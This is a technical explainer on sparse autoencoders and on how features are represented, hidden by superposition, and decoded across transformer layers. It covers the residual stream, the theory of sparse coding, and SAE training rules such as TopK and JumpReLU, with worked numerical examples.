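# Sparse autoencoders and features shared across neural network layers

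## Features, activations and layers in a transformer

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each state of the larger network as a weighted sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

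Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on one layer at a time. Much of the information present at one layer still seems to be present at the next, so separate autoencoders learn the same feature repeatedly, with no record that the copies are related. Researchers have therefore tried to match features between layers, or to learn one set of features for many layers at once. Both approaches require a definition of "the same" feature at two layers, which is harder to give than it seems.

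### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called the activation vector and is written x, or x_l when the layer l matters. d is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer of a standard transformer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other token positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with neurons of its own, then transforms what stands at each position separately. Neither part replaces the activation vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length d and adds it on. With a_l for the output of the attention module in layer l and p_l for the output of the MLP,

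x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + p_l.

Applying the rule from the bottom of the stack upwards gives

x_l = x_0 + (a_1 + p_1) + (a_2 + p_2) + … + (a_l + p_l),

where x_0 is the vector that the model assigns to the token before the first layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out this sum. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for any fixed input amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant.

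The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

A sum keeps what goes into it. Let v be any direction of length 1. The amount of v in the stream at layer 12 is the inner product

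v·x_12 = v·x_4 + v·(everything that layers 5 to 12 added).

If the later layers add nothing along v, the last term is zero and the component along v is the same at layer 12 as at layer 4. No layer has to copy it forward, but some layer has to add its negative to remove it.

Information stays in the residual stream by default, but the architecture does not guarantee this, and some layers probably remove some of it. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract what they detect. A plausible reason for removing information is that the stream is crowded. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

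Measurements on whole activation vectors are consistent with this. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, compared the vectors at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average, and found that they are more similar in larger models. This is only weak evidence about any particular piece of information, because two long vectors can point in nearly the same direction even when a small component of one is missing from the other.

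### From neurons to directions

Some neurons come close to standing for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron near the end of that network responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have similar neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes one in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B that is activated by text from several well-separated clusters of meaning.

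Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are harder to count than to find. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), standard scores confuse them with neurons that respond to one word with several senses. The study looked at neurons that these scores flag as polysemantic, using inputs that contain such words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form. For example, a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank".

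A neuron can respond to unrelated things when a network represents them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents lipstick by the pair of values (0.6, 0.8) and boars by (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is active for both, so it is hard to interpret on its own. But the two patterns are perpendicular, so projecting the network's state onto (0.6, 0.8) separates them completely, giving 1 for lipstick and 0 for boars.

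There is no reason for a feature in the residual stream to lie along an axis, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Inside an MLP the axes do matter, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours one neuron per meaning. A network may also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition and forces features to share neurons. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons. In the lipstick example, the neurons are polysemantic even though there are two neurons for only two features.

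In this literature, a feature mostly means a property of the input that the network represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in the space of activation vectors. If this is right, one can measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction, and strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream. An old example comes from word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

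The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features that a network uses, and it is almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes at least two directions, so a method that assigns one direction to each feature can at best cover it in pieces. The weak version covers only some features. It has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it was never meant to cover the feature that failed.

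Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. In a network trained on records of Othello games, for example, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Linear classifiers that had to tell black discs from white ones in the network's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. When they instead had to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. By the same standard, the claim that a feature lies along a direction in layers 5 to 12 is eight claims, and each needs its own evidence.

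### Notation

If features are directions and only a few are present at any one token, an activation vector should be close to a short sum:

x_l = D_l z_l + error.

The dictionary D_l is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and each column is one direction. The sparse code z_l is a list of m numbers, of which only k are nonzero. The positions of those k numbers, called the support of the code, identify the active columns, and the numbers themselves give the strengths. L is the number of layers under study. In one setup that Lawson and colleagues used for the small language model Pythia-70m, d is 512, m is 32,768 and k is 32, so each activation vector becomes a weighted sum of 32 columns, slightly less than one in a thousand.

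Training produces D_l, but its columns are not guaranteed to be the directions the network uses. This report therefore uses "latent" for a column together with its entry in the code, and treats a latent as a candidate for a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

Most methods for several layers differ in whether D, z or both vary by layer. One approach fits D_l and z_l separately at each layer and then matches the results. Another uses a single D for all L layers and lets the code z vary. A crosscoder uses a single z and gives each layer its own directions. Each choice involves an assumption about what makes a feature at one layer the same as a feature at another.

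### What "the same feature" can mean

In the most literal sense, two layers share a feature if it has the same direction at both. This can be checked with the cosine between two dictionary columns, which requires only the trained weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that vectors from two points in a network are not comparable just because they have the same number of entries, and that comparing them requires an explicit map from one space to the other. In the residual stream, the identity map is an obvious candidate, because x_8 is x_4 plus further terms and the same coordinates can serve for both. Rotating the whole stream also leaves the angle between the two directions unchanged. But a network can move a feature to new coordinates at later layers, so some earlier work, which Lawson and colleagues build on, learned a separate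 linear transformation for each layer before making any comparisons.

The direction along which a network writes a feature may not be the best direction for reading it, a distinction Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with (1, 0) gives 1 for "cat" but also 0.6 for "happy", whereas (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best reading direction therefore depends on which other features are present, and it can change between layers even if the writing direction does not. Comparisons of dictionary columns concern writing directions.

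Another criterion is whether the feature is active on the same tokens at both layers, regardless of its direction. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, so the feature itself has no layer, though its direction does. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) adopt the same-token criterion in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and call a change of direction from layer to layer "feature drift". Testing this criterion requires running text through the model and comparing activity at the two layers, so the result depends on the text.

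The most demanding standard is that a feature has the same causal role at both layers, so that intervening on it at either layer has the same effect on the model's output. Lee and colleagues insist that whether a feature is present in the activations and whether the rest of the network uses it are separate questions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction in *Scaling Monosemanticity* when they tested selected latents of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked whether the supposed concept was present in the text when the latent was active, and then whether changing the latent's activity changed the model's output in the expected way. Causal role can vary with depth even for one property. In a 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, interventions on properties such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer.

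An invented example, a feature for "this token lies inside a quotation" in a twelve-layer model, shows how these criteria can give different results. In layer 4, an attention head adds 3u to the residual stream at every token between quotation marks, where u is a unit vector. In layer 8, the MLP detects u and adds −3u + 3w, where w is perpendicular to u. This erases the component along u and writes the same information along w. Layers 9 and 10 use w to make a closing quotation mark more likely. The component along w stays in the stream after that, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Layer 11 reuses u to represent "this token belongs to a numbered list".

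| Comparison | Direction | Active tokens | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| u at layer 4 and w at layer 8 | different | same | same |
| w at layer 8 and w at layer 11 | same | same | different |
| u at layer 4 and u at layer 11 | same | different | different |

The top row looks this way because manually adding u at layer 4 or w at layer 8 produces a closing quotation mark. Adding w at layer 11 has no effect.

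Matching features by direction would link the quotation feature at layer 4 to the list feature at layer 11 and miss the quotation feature's real continuation at layer 8. Matching them by the tokens on which they are active avoids that error, but it would fail on a sample of text in which the numbered lists consisted entirely of quotations and quotations occurred nowhere else. It also cannot show that w is idle by layer 11. Only interventions can show this, and they must be run separately for each feature and layer, which is probably why large comparisons use directions and activity instead.

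### A short history

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders predates the transformer. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes to break natural images into small recurring patterns and compared these with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers in signal processing were working at the time on the related problem of writing a signal as a sum of a few elements from an oversized dictionary. Yun and colleagues brought dictionary learning to transformers in 2021, fitting one dictionary to the residual stream at many layers using iterative optimisation rather than an autoencoder. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders on language models, one location at a time. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model in May 2024. Later that year, Lawson and colleagues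 trained a single autoencoder on every layer of the residual stream, and in October Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which also models many layers jointly. In *fmxcoders* (2026), Demou, Koromilas and colleagues redesigned the crosscoder so that each latent draws on more of the layers it reads.

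## How superposition hides features

Suppose we know the complete dictionary D of one layer, with a column of length 1 for every feature that the network represents there. Given an activation vector x, we only need to find the sparse code z for which x = Dz. In practice, researchers have to learn D as well. But finding z can be hard even when D is known, because the columns of D cannot all be perpendicular when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

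### Packing many features into few dimensions

As with "cat" and "happy" in the previous section, the inner product of x with a column d_i mixes feature i with the others:

d_i·x = z_i + Σ_(j≠i) z_j (d_i·d_j).

The first term is the strength we want, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference is zero when the features' directions are perpendicular, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. If the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit can grow exponentially with d. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/64.

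Inactive features have z_j = 0 and contribute nothing to the sum. So if only a few features are active at any one token, a network can store many more features than it has dimensions, with only occasional interference between them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The columns are 1 and −1, so x = z_1 − z_2. A decoder can report feature 1 when x is positive and feature 2 when x is negative, and it goes wrong only when both are active. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. The decoder does better because of the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so stops feature 2 from registering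 as a negative amount of feature 1.

### The toy models of 2022

Whether a network would learn such an arrangement by itself was an open question until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained some very small ones. The input was a list of m artificial features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list through d numbers and then rebuild it:

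ẑ = ReLU(DᵀDz + b).

Training adjusted D and the bias b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. A second network without the ReLU served as a control.

The control always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were always active, but it stored more of them as they became rarer. With five features and two dimensions, it stored only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions, when features were always active. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

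Storing a feature lowers the training loss on that feature but adds interference that raises the loss on the others. In the linear control, storing any feature beyond the first d always adds more loss through interference than it removes. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, although it shrinks the outputs for active features too.

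In larger runs, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features tended to settle into small geometric groups. Each feature in a pair of opposites took up half a dimension, each feature in a triangle two thirds, and each feature in a pentagon two fifths. Features switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room, neighbouring directions if there was less room, and a single merged direction if there was even less. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

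Elhage and colleagues thought that some of this geometry was probably peculiar to their model, and later theory supports this. Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, analysed a related model with a quadratic loss. Their model favours one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons. It also gives a more precise condition for sharing dimensions. Features do so only if their values are more heavy-tailed than a normal distribution, as measured by the fourth moment. For a feature that is simply on or off, and more often off, this means being on less than about 21% of the time. More recently, Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features can help to reconstruct one another, and their networks placed such features in clusters and rings.

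The toy models show that superposition can arise from ordinary training when features are sparse. They provide much less evidence about what a language model's dictionary looks like, which matters for decoding.

### Three directions in a plane

A triangle is small enough to decode by hand. Take unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair has inner product −0.5, so μ, the largest overlap, is 0.5. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers the feature activations exactly.

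Now let features 1 and 2 both be active at strength 1. Then x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87), and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, only the two active features have nonzero readings, but each reading is half the true strength because each feature subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. Doubling the output would correct these readings but make the previous example wrong, since its reading of 1 was already correct.

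The vector x also equals −d_3. The three columns sum to zero, so adding any number c to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, and every code of the form (1 + c, 1 + c, c) reconstructs it perfectly. If strengths may be negative, c = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), which has one active feature where the true code has two, so a search for the sparsest code would return the wrong answer. If strengths cannot be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, c must be at least zero and the sparsest code is the true one, (1, 1, 0). But when all three features are equally active, they sum to zero, the same vector as when none is active, so no rule can distinguish the two cases.

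### How many active features a dictionary can guarantee

x has at most one code with k or fewer active features if every set of 2k or fewer columns of D is linearly independent. If two different codes gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and D would map it to zero, which linear independence rules out. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) restate this classical condition for neural networks in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They add that checking it directly is usually intractable because there are too many sets of columns.

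The largest overlap μ provides a cheaper test. Suppose s columns do cancel, with weights c_1 to c_s, and let c_1 be the largest in size. The inner product of the whole sum with d_1 is zero, so

c_1 = −Σ_(j≥2) c_j (d_1·d_j).

Each of the s − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c_1| in size. They can add up to c_1 only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1, so it takes at least 1 + 1/μ columns to cancel. A code with k active features is therefore unique, among codes with no more than k, whenever

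k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For the triangle this gives k < 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. The false code (0, 0, −1) appeared when two features were active.

A small μ would make the guarantee generous, but geometry limits how small it can be. Put all the inner products between columns into the m-by-m matrix G = DᵀD. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squared entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, and then comes to m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives a floor for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be below the average, so

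μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. The triangle meets it exactly.

For a layer with d = 4,096 and a dictionary of m = 65,536 columns, the bound is about 0.015, so even the best possible dictionary of that size guarantees a unique code only up to k = 33. Changing m barely changes this limit as long as m is several times d, because the bound stays close to 1/√d. Doubling this limit on k takes about four times as many dimensions. Real dictionaries would do worse. In a random dictionary of this size, the largest of the two billion or so overlaps would be around 0.1, which guarantees a unique code only up to k = 5.

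### Why typical codes are easier

These guarantees hold for every possible code, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes that all the interference has the same sign and that every overlap is as large as the largest one. With random directions, some interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels and the total grows with the square root of k rather than k.

In a rough calculation with random directions in 4,096 dimensions and every active feature at strength 1, the interference on a single reading is typically about 0.09 at k = 33. Among 65,536 columns, the largest false reading will be about 0.4 and the weakest true reading about 0.8, so a simple threshold separates them. The overlap test guarantees this separation for only five active features in such a dictionary. At k = 100, the typical interference is 0.16, the largest false reading is about 0.67 and the weakest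 true one is about 0.61, so any threshold makes some mistakes.

Better decoders can recover codes with more active features. The relevant theory, compressed sensing, replaces μ with a condition on groups of columns called restricted isometry: D must roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code. Random dictionaries very probably satisfy it once d exceeds some constant times k·ln(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active, for which the formula gives about 920 dimensions if the constant is 1. In their simulations, decoding began to work at a constant of about 2, which would mean roughly 1,840 dimensions, still well within the 4,096 of a typical language model. By the same rule of thumb, with a constant of 2, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 random directions could support about 400 active features, compared with the 33 that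 the overlap bound can guarantee at best.

A purely linear readout needs many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that for a single linear map to work for every combination, the number of dimensions must be nearly proportional to k². Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated this at about 20,000 for the same example. But Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only values of k up to the order of the logarithm of m, the number of features, which is about 14 for a million features. The 20,000 figure is therefore at best a rough guide at k = 100.

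How far these results carry over to a trained network depends on its dictionary, which is not random. The toy models suggest that correlated features get perpendicular directions when there is room, which would make the combinations that occur in practice easier to decode than random ones. But the same models merge correlated features when space is short, and the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found would also put features that occur together close to one another. It is therefore unclear whether the dictionary's structure makes decoding easier or harder. Researchers who know the dictionary can at least test decoding on realistic combinations, even when they cannot prove that it works for all of them.

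### Finding the sparse code

A unique code can still be hard to find. The direct method is to try every possible support, solve for the strengths by ordinary least squares, and keep the smallest support that rebuilds x. With 65,536 columns and 33 active features, there are about 10^122 supports to try. There is probably no shortcut that always works. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1995 result that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast for every dictionary and every x would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

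The usual way round this is to stop counting the active features and add up their strengths instead. The solver looks for the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_i|,

where λ sets the price of activity. The second term is called the L1 penalty. With D fixed, this objective is convex, so a solver that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. (Klindt and colleagues attach the hardness result to this formula, but it belongs to the version that counts.) In the triangle with non-negative strengths, the codes that rebuild x add up to 2 + 3c, which is smallest at c = 0, where the third feature drops out. So here the cheapest code is also the sparsest.

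This agreement holds for every code with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, and for much larger k under a strong enough form of restricted isometry. Outside those conditions, L1 minimisation may still succeed on a particular input, or it may spread one feature's strength over several similar columns. L1 minimisation also makes the strengths slightly too small whenever λ is above zero, because the penalty grows with them.

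Solvers reach the answer in steps. ISTA and its faster variant FISTA repeatedly adjust the code to reduce the error, then shrink every entry towards zero. Matching pursuit, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds into an autoencoder, picks the column that best matches x, subtracts that column's share, and repeats on the remainder. For the triangle, a version that allows only positive inner products starts with d_1 at strength 0.5. The remainder then has an inner product of 0.75 with d_2, up from 0.5 at the start, because the first step removed part of the interference from feature 1. Over further steps, the strength of feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.875 to 0.97, and that of feature 2 from 0.75 to 0.94 to 0.98. Both approach 1, while feature 3 stays at zero.

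### What a single pass misses

A sparse autoencoder has no such loop. Its encoder typically computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, with the same W and b for every input. This is called amortised inference because the encoder is trained once and then needs little computation for each new input. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy relative to the best code for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

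*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder of this kind can recover every code when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. This holds even where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory.

The triangle shows why. Let w be the row of W that should detect feature 1, and suppose at first that there is no bias. The detector must output 1 for d_1, d_1 + d_2 and d_1 + d_3, so w·d_1 = 1 and w·d_2 = w·d_3 = 0. But d_1 = −(d_2 + d_3), so w·d_1 must also be 0, which is a contradiction. A bias of 1 would give the right output for these three inputs, but d_2 alone would then also activate the detector. The general proof has the same structure. Pairs of features require every detector to have zero response to every other feature, and m detectors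 cannot all do that with only d numbers as input.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of all codes, so it doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues note earlier proofs that one pass recovers the support with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. The encoder's accuracy also depends on which features occur together. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the triangle are never active at once in the training data. Then the row w = (1, 0.58) computes z_1 − z_3, and after the ReLU the output equals z_1 on every training input. If features 1 and 3 later appear together at equal strength, the output is zero even though feature 1 is active. An iterative solver avoids this error because it works from x and D alone.

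Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test, also with three features in two dimensions. They withheld the pair of features 1 and 3 during training. Even an autoencoder trained on the true codes failed on that pair, while sparse coding recovered all three features. In larger simulations, with 50 to 10,000 features, they gave FISTA the true dictionary. The correlation between its codes and the true ones stayed at 0.95 or above, although the paper's conclusion gives the minimum as 0.83. Either figure indicates that superposition alone did not make these problems unsolvable.

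The size of the gap for a known dictionary is less certain. O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored almost 10% higher than the one-pass encoder on correlation with the true codes, and solving for each input separately scored highest. The best score was only about 0.75, which is not surprising because 8 dimensions is slightly below the 10 or so that the rule of thumb above gives. The feature strengths were also drawn from a normal distribution, so half were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative values. This may explain part of the solver's lead, but it would not explain why the hidden layer improved on the one-pass encoder if both encoders ended in a ReLU.

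A better solver is also less useful when the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders and found no meaningful improvement. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews several such comparisons and finds that the benefit of iterating depends on the task.

### Features built by two layers

So far the whole of a feature has been present in the one vector x. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this can fail in a transformer, because of the way layers add to the residual stream. Leave attention aside and write f_8 and f_9 for what the MLPs of layers 8 and 9 compute. Then

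x_9 = x_7 + f_8(x_7) + f_9(x_7 + f_8(x_7)).

Layer 9 receives everything that layer 8 has written. But if layer 9's neurons are mostly insensitive to that addition, the last term is close to f_9(x_7), and the two layers in effect process the same input almost in parallel, like one MLP with twice as many neurons. If a feature takes only one step to compute and the model has layers to spare, nothing obvious in training confines it to a single layer. Some of the neurons that compute it may be in layer 8 and the rest in layer 9, an arrangement called cross-layer superposition.

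The triangle can illustrate what looking at a single layer would miss. Suppose layer 8 outputs the horizontal coordinate and layer 9 outputs the vertical one. Features 2 and 3 both appear as −0.5 in layer 8, so no decoder can tell them apart from that layer alone. Feature 1 has no effect on layer 9's output. Both coordinates together recover the original plane, where any single active feature can be identified exactly.

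Unlike the layers' separate outputs, the residual stream x_9 contains what both layers wrote, so an autoencoder trained on it could in principle find the complete feature. One trained on x_8 would find only layer 8's share. Suppose each layer writes half of the feature along the same direction. At layer 8 the reading is 0.5, which is below the largest false reading of 0.67 in the random dictionary with 100 active features, so a threshold would either discard the feature or let in false ones. At layer 9 the reading is 1, above every false reading. Someone comparing the two autoencoders would then conclude that the feature begins at layer 9, although half of it was already present at layer 8.

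It is not known how common this is in real models. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features seem to grow gradually over several layers, as one would expect if several layers build them together. They caution that one layer might instead produce the whole feature and the next merely amplify it. Removing what layer 8 wrote along the feature's direction and checking whether layer 9 still adds its part could help separate these explanations. Layer 9's contribution should disappear if it was only amplifying, but mostly survive if the two layers were working in parallel.

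## How a sparse autoencoder decodes one layer

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary and a fast way to compute sparse codes at the same time, using only a large sample of activation vectors. It is trained without a list of target features, and no term in its training objective measures whether a person can interpret the result.

### From text to a trained dictionary

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and save every token's activation vector at the chosen layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama-3.1-8B with a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. The paper cut each document to 1,024 tokens and dropped the vectors at the special tokens that mark a document's beginning and end. Because vectors from the same document tend to resemble each other, it shuffled together vectors from many documents.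 It also rescaled the vectors to an average length of √d so that the same settings could be used at every layer.

The encoder is the single pass from the previous section, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the resulting code:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

The offset c can absorb whatever all the vectors have in common. The basic model is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i,

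which is the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty from the previous section. For each batch of vectors, the training program calculates how the loss would change with every number in W, b, D and c, and moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used batches of 4,096 vectors and a billion tokens in total.

Training can lower the L1 penalty without making z sparser, because halving every strength in z and doubling every column of D halves the penalty but leaves x̂ unchanged. Many researchers prevent this by rescaling the columns to length 1 after each step. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

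A small example shows what the encoder and decoder compute. Take two dimensions and three columns:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.28, 0.96), d_3 = (−0.8, −0.6).

Let the rows of W be the same three vectors, which is a common starting point for training, and set b and c to zero. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and

Wx = (2, 0.56, −1.6)

z = (2, 0.56, 0)

x̂ = 2d_1 + 0.56d_2 = (2.16, 0.54).

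The ReLU sets the negative reading for latent 3 to zero. Latent 2 is incorrectly active because its direction overlaps with d_1. The squared error is 0.31, and the penalty adds 0.26 with λ = 0.1.

Training could remove the false reading by lowering latent 2's bias to −0.56. The code would then be (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction would be exact. But the same bias applies when feature 2 is active, so at a true strength of 2, latent 2 would read only 1.44. In two dimensions with three columns, training might instead turn row 2 of W away from d_1. With tens of thousands of columns, no row can be turned away from all the others. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this as a choice between false positives, which make the code less sparse, and strengths that are systematically too low.

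### Changing the sparsity rule

The L1 penalty lowers the strengths further, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose one feature is active at strength s and its column is exactly right. If the code gives it strength z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 2 becomes 1.9, while a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength, and any feature below 0.1 disappears from the code.

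The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took it from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey. It computes

z = TopK(Wx + b),

where TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error alone, so nothing pushes the strengths down, and researchers can choose k directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In the example, k = 1 keeps the reading of 2, discards the 0.56 and rebuilds x exactly.

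But TopK uses the same k for every token. Suppose a second token has features 1 and 2 both active at strength 2. Latents 1 and 2 then each have a value of 2.56, which is a little high because the features overlap, and TopK with k = 1 discards one of them. If a third token has x = (0.1, 0), which is mostly noise, TopK still keeps one latent, with a value of 0.1.

Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which pools the readings from a batch of n tokens and keeps the n·k largest. For these three tokens with k = 1, it keeps 2, 2.56 and 2.56, so the first token gets one active latent, the second gets two and the third gets none. In a model they trained this way, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token and was lowest at the marker that opens a text, where there is little to represent. Because a token's code should not depend on which other tokens share its batch,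 they switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it to the smallest reading kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, uses thresholds from the start. Each latent has its own threshold θ_i, and

z_i = (Wx + b)_i if this is above θ_i, and otherwise 0.

Thresholds of 1 keep the 2 in the example, remove the 0.56, and let a true reading for feature 2 pass through at full strength. They determine whether a feature is active without changing how strong it is. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it does not grow with their strengths and causes no shrinkage.

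The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly affects only the few tokens whose readings lie just above or below it. The loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly, however, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the readings within a narrow window around θ_i. Training raises the threshold if keeping those readings reduces the squared error by less than λ, and lowers it if the reduction is greater than λ. With this method, researchers cannot set the average number of active latents in advance, so they have to train with several values of λ.

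None of the newer rules is clearly the best. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave reconstructions at least as accurate as TopK's for the same number of active latents. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels Bussmann and colleagues tried. But when they ran the language model on the reconstructions, BatchTopK did better only at the sparsest level.

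### What the usual measures miss

Papers usually plot reconstruction error against the average number of active latents, often written L0, because a code with more active latents can rebuild x more easily. A dictionary can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a column for every possible activation vector. It would rebuild each vector with a single active latent but show nothing about the structure of the vectors.

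Most researchers report the error as a share of the variance. Unexplained variance is

average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing x̄ every time scores 1. Explained variance is 1 minus this number. He and colleagues divide by ‖x‖² instead, which gives a better-looking score when x̄ is long, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

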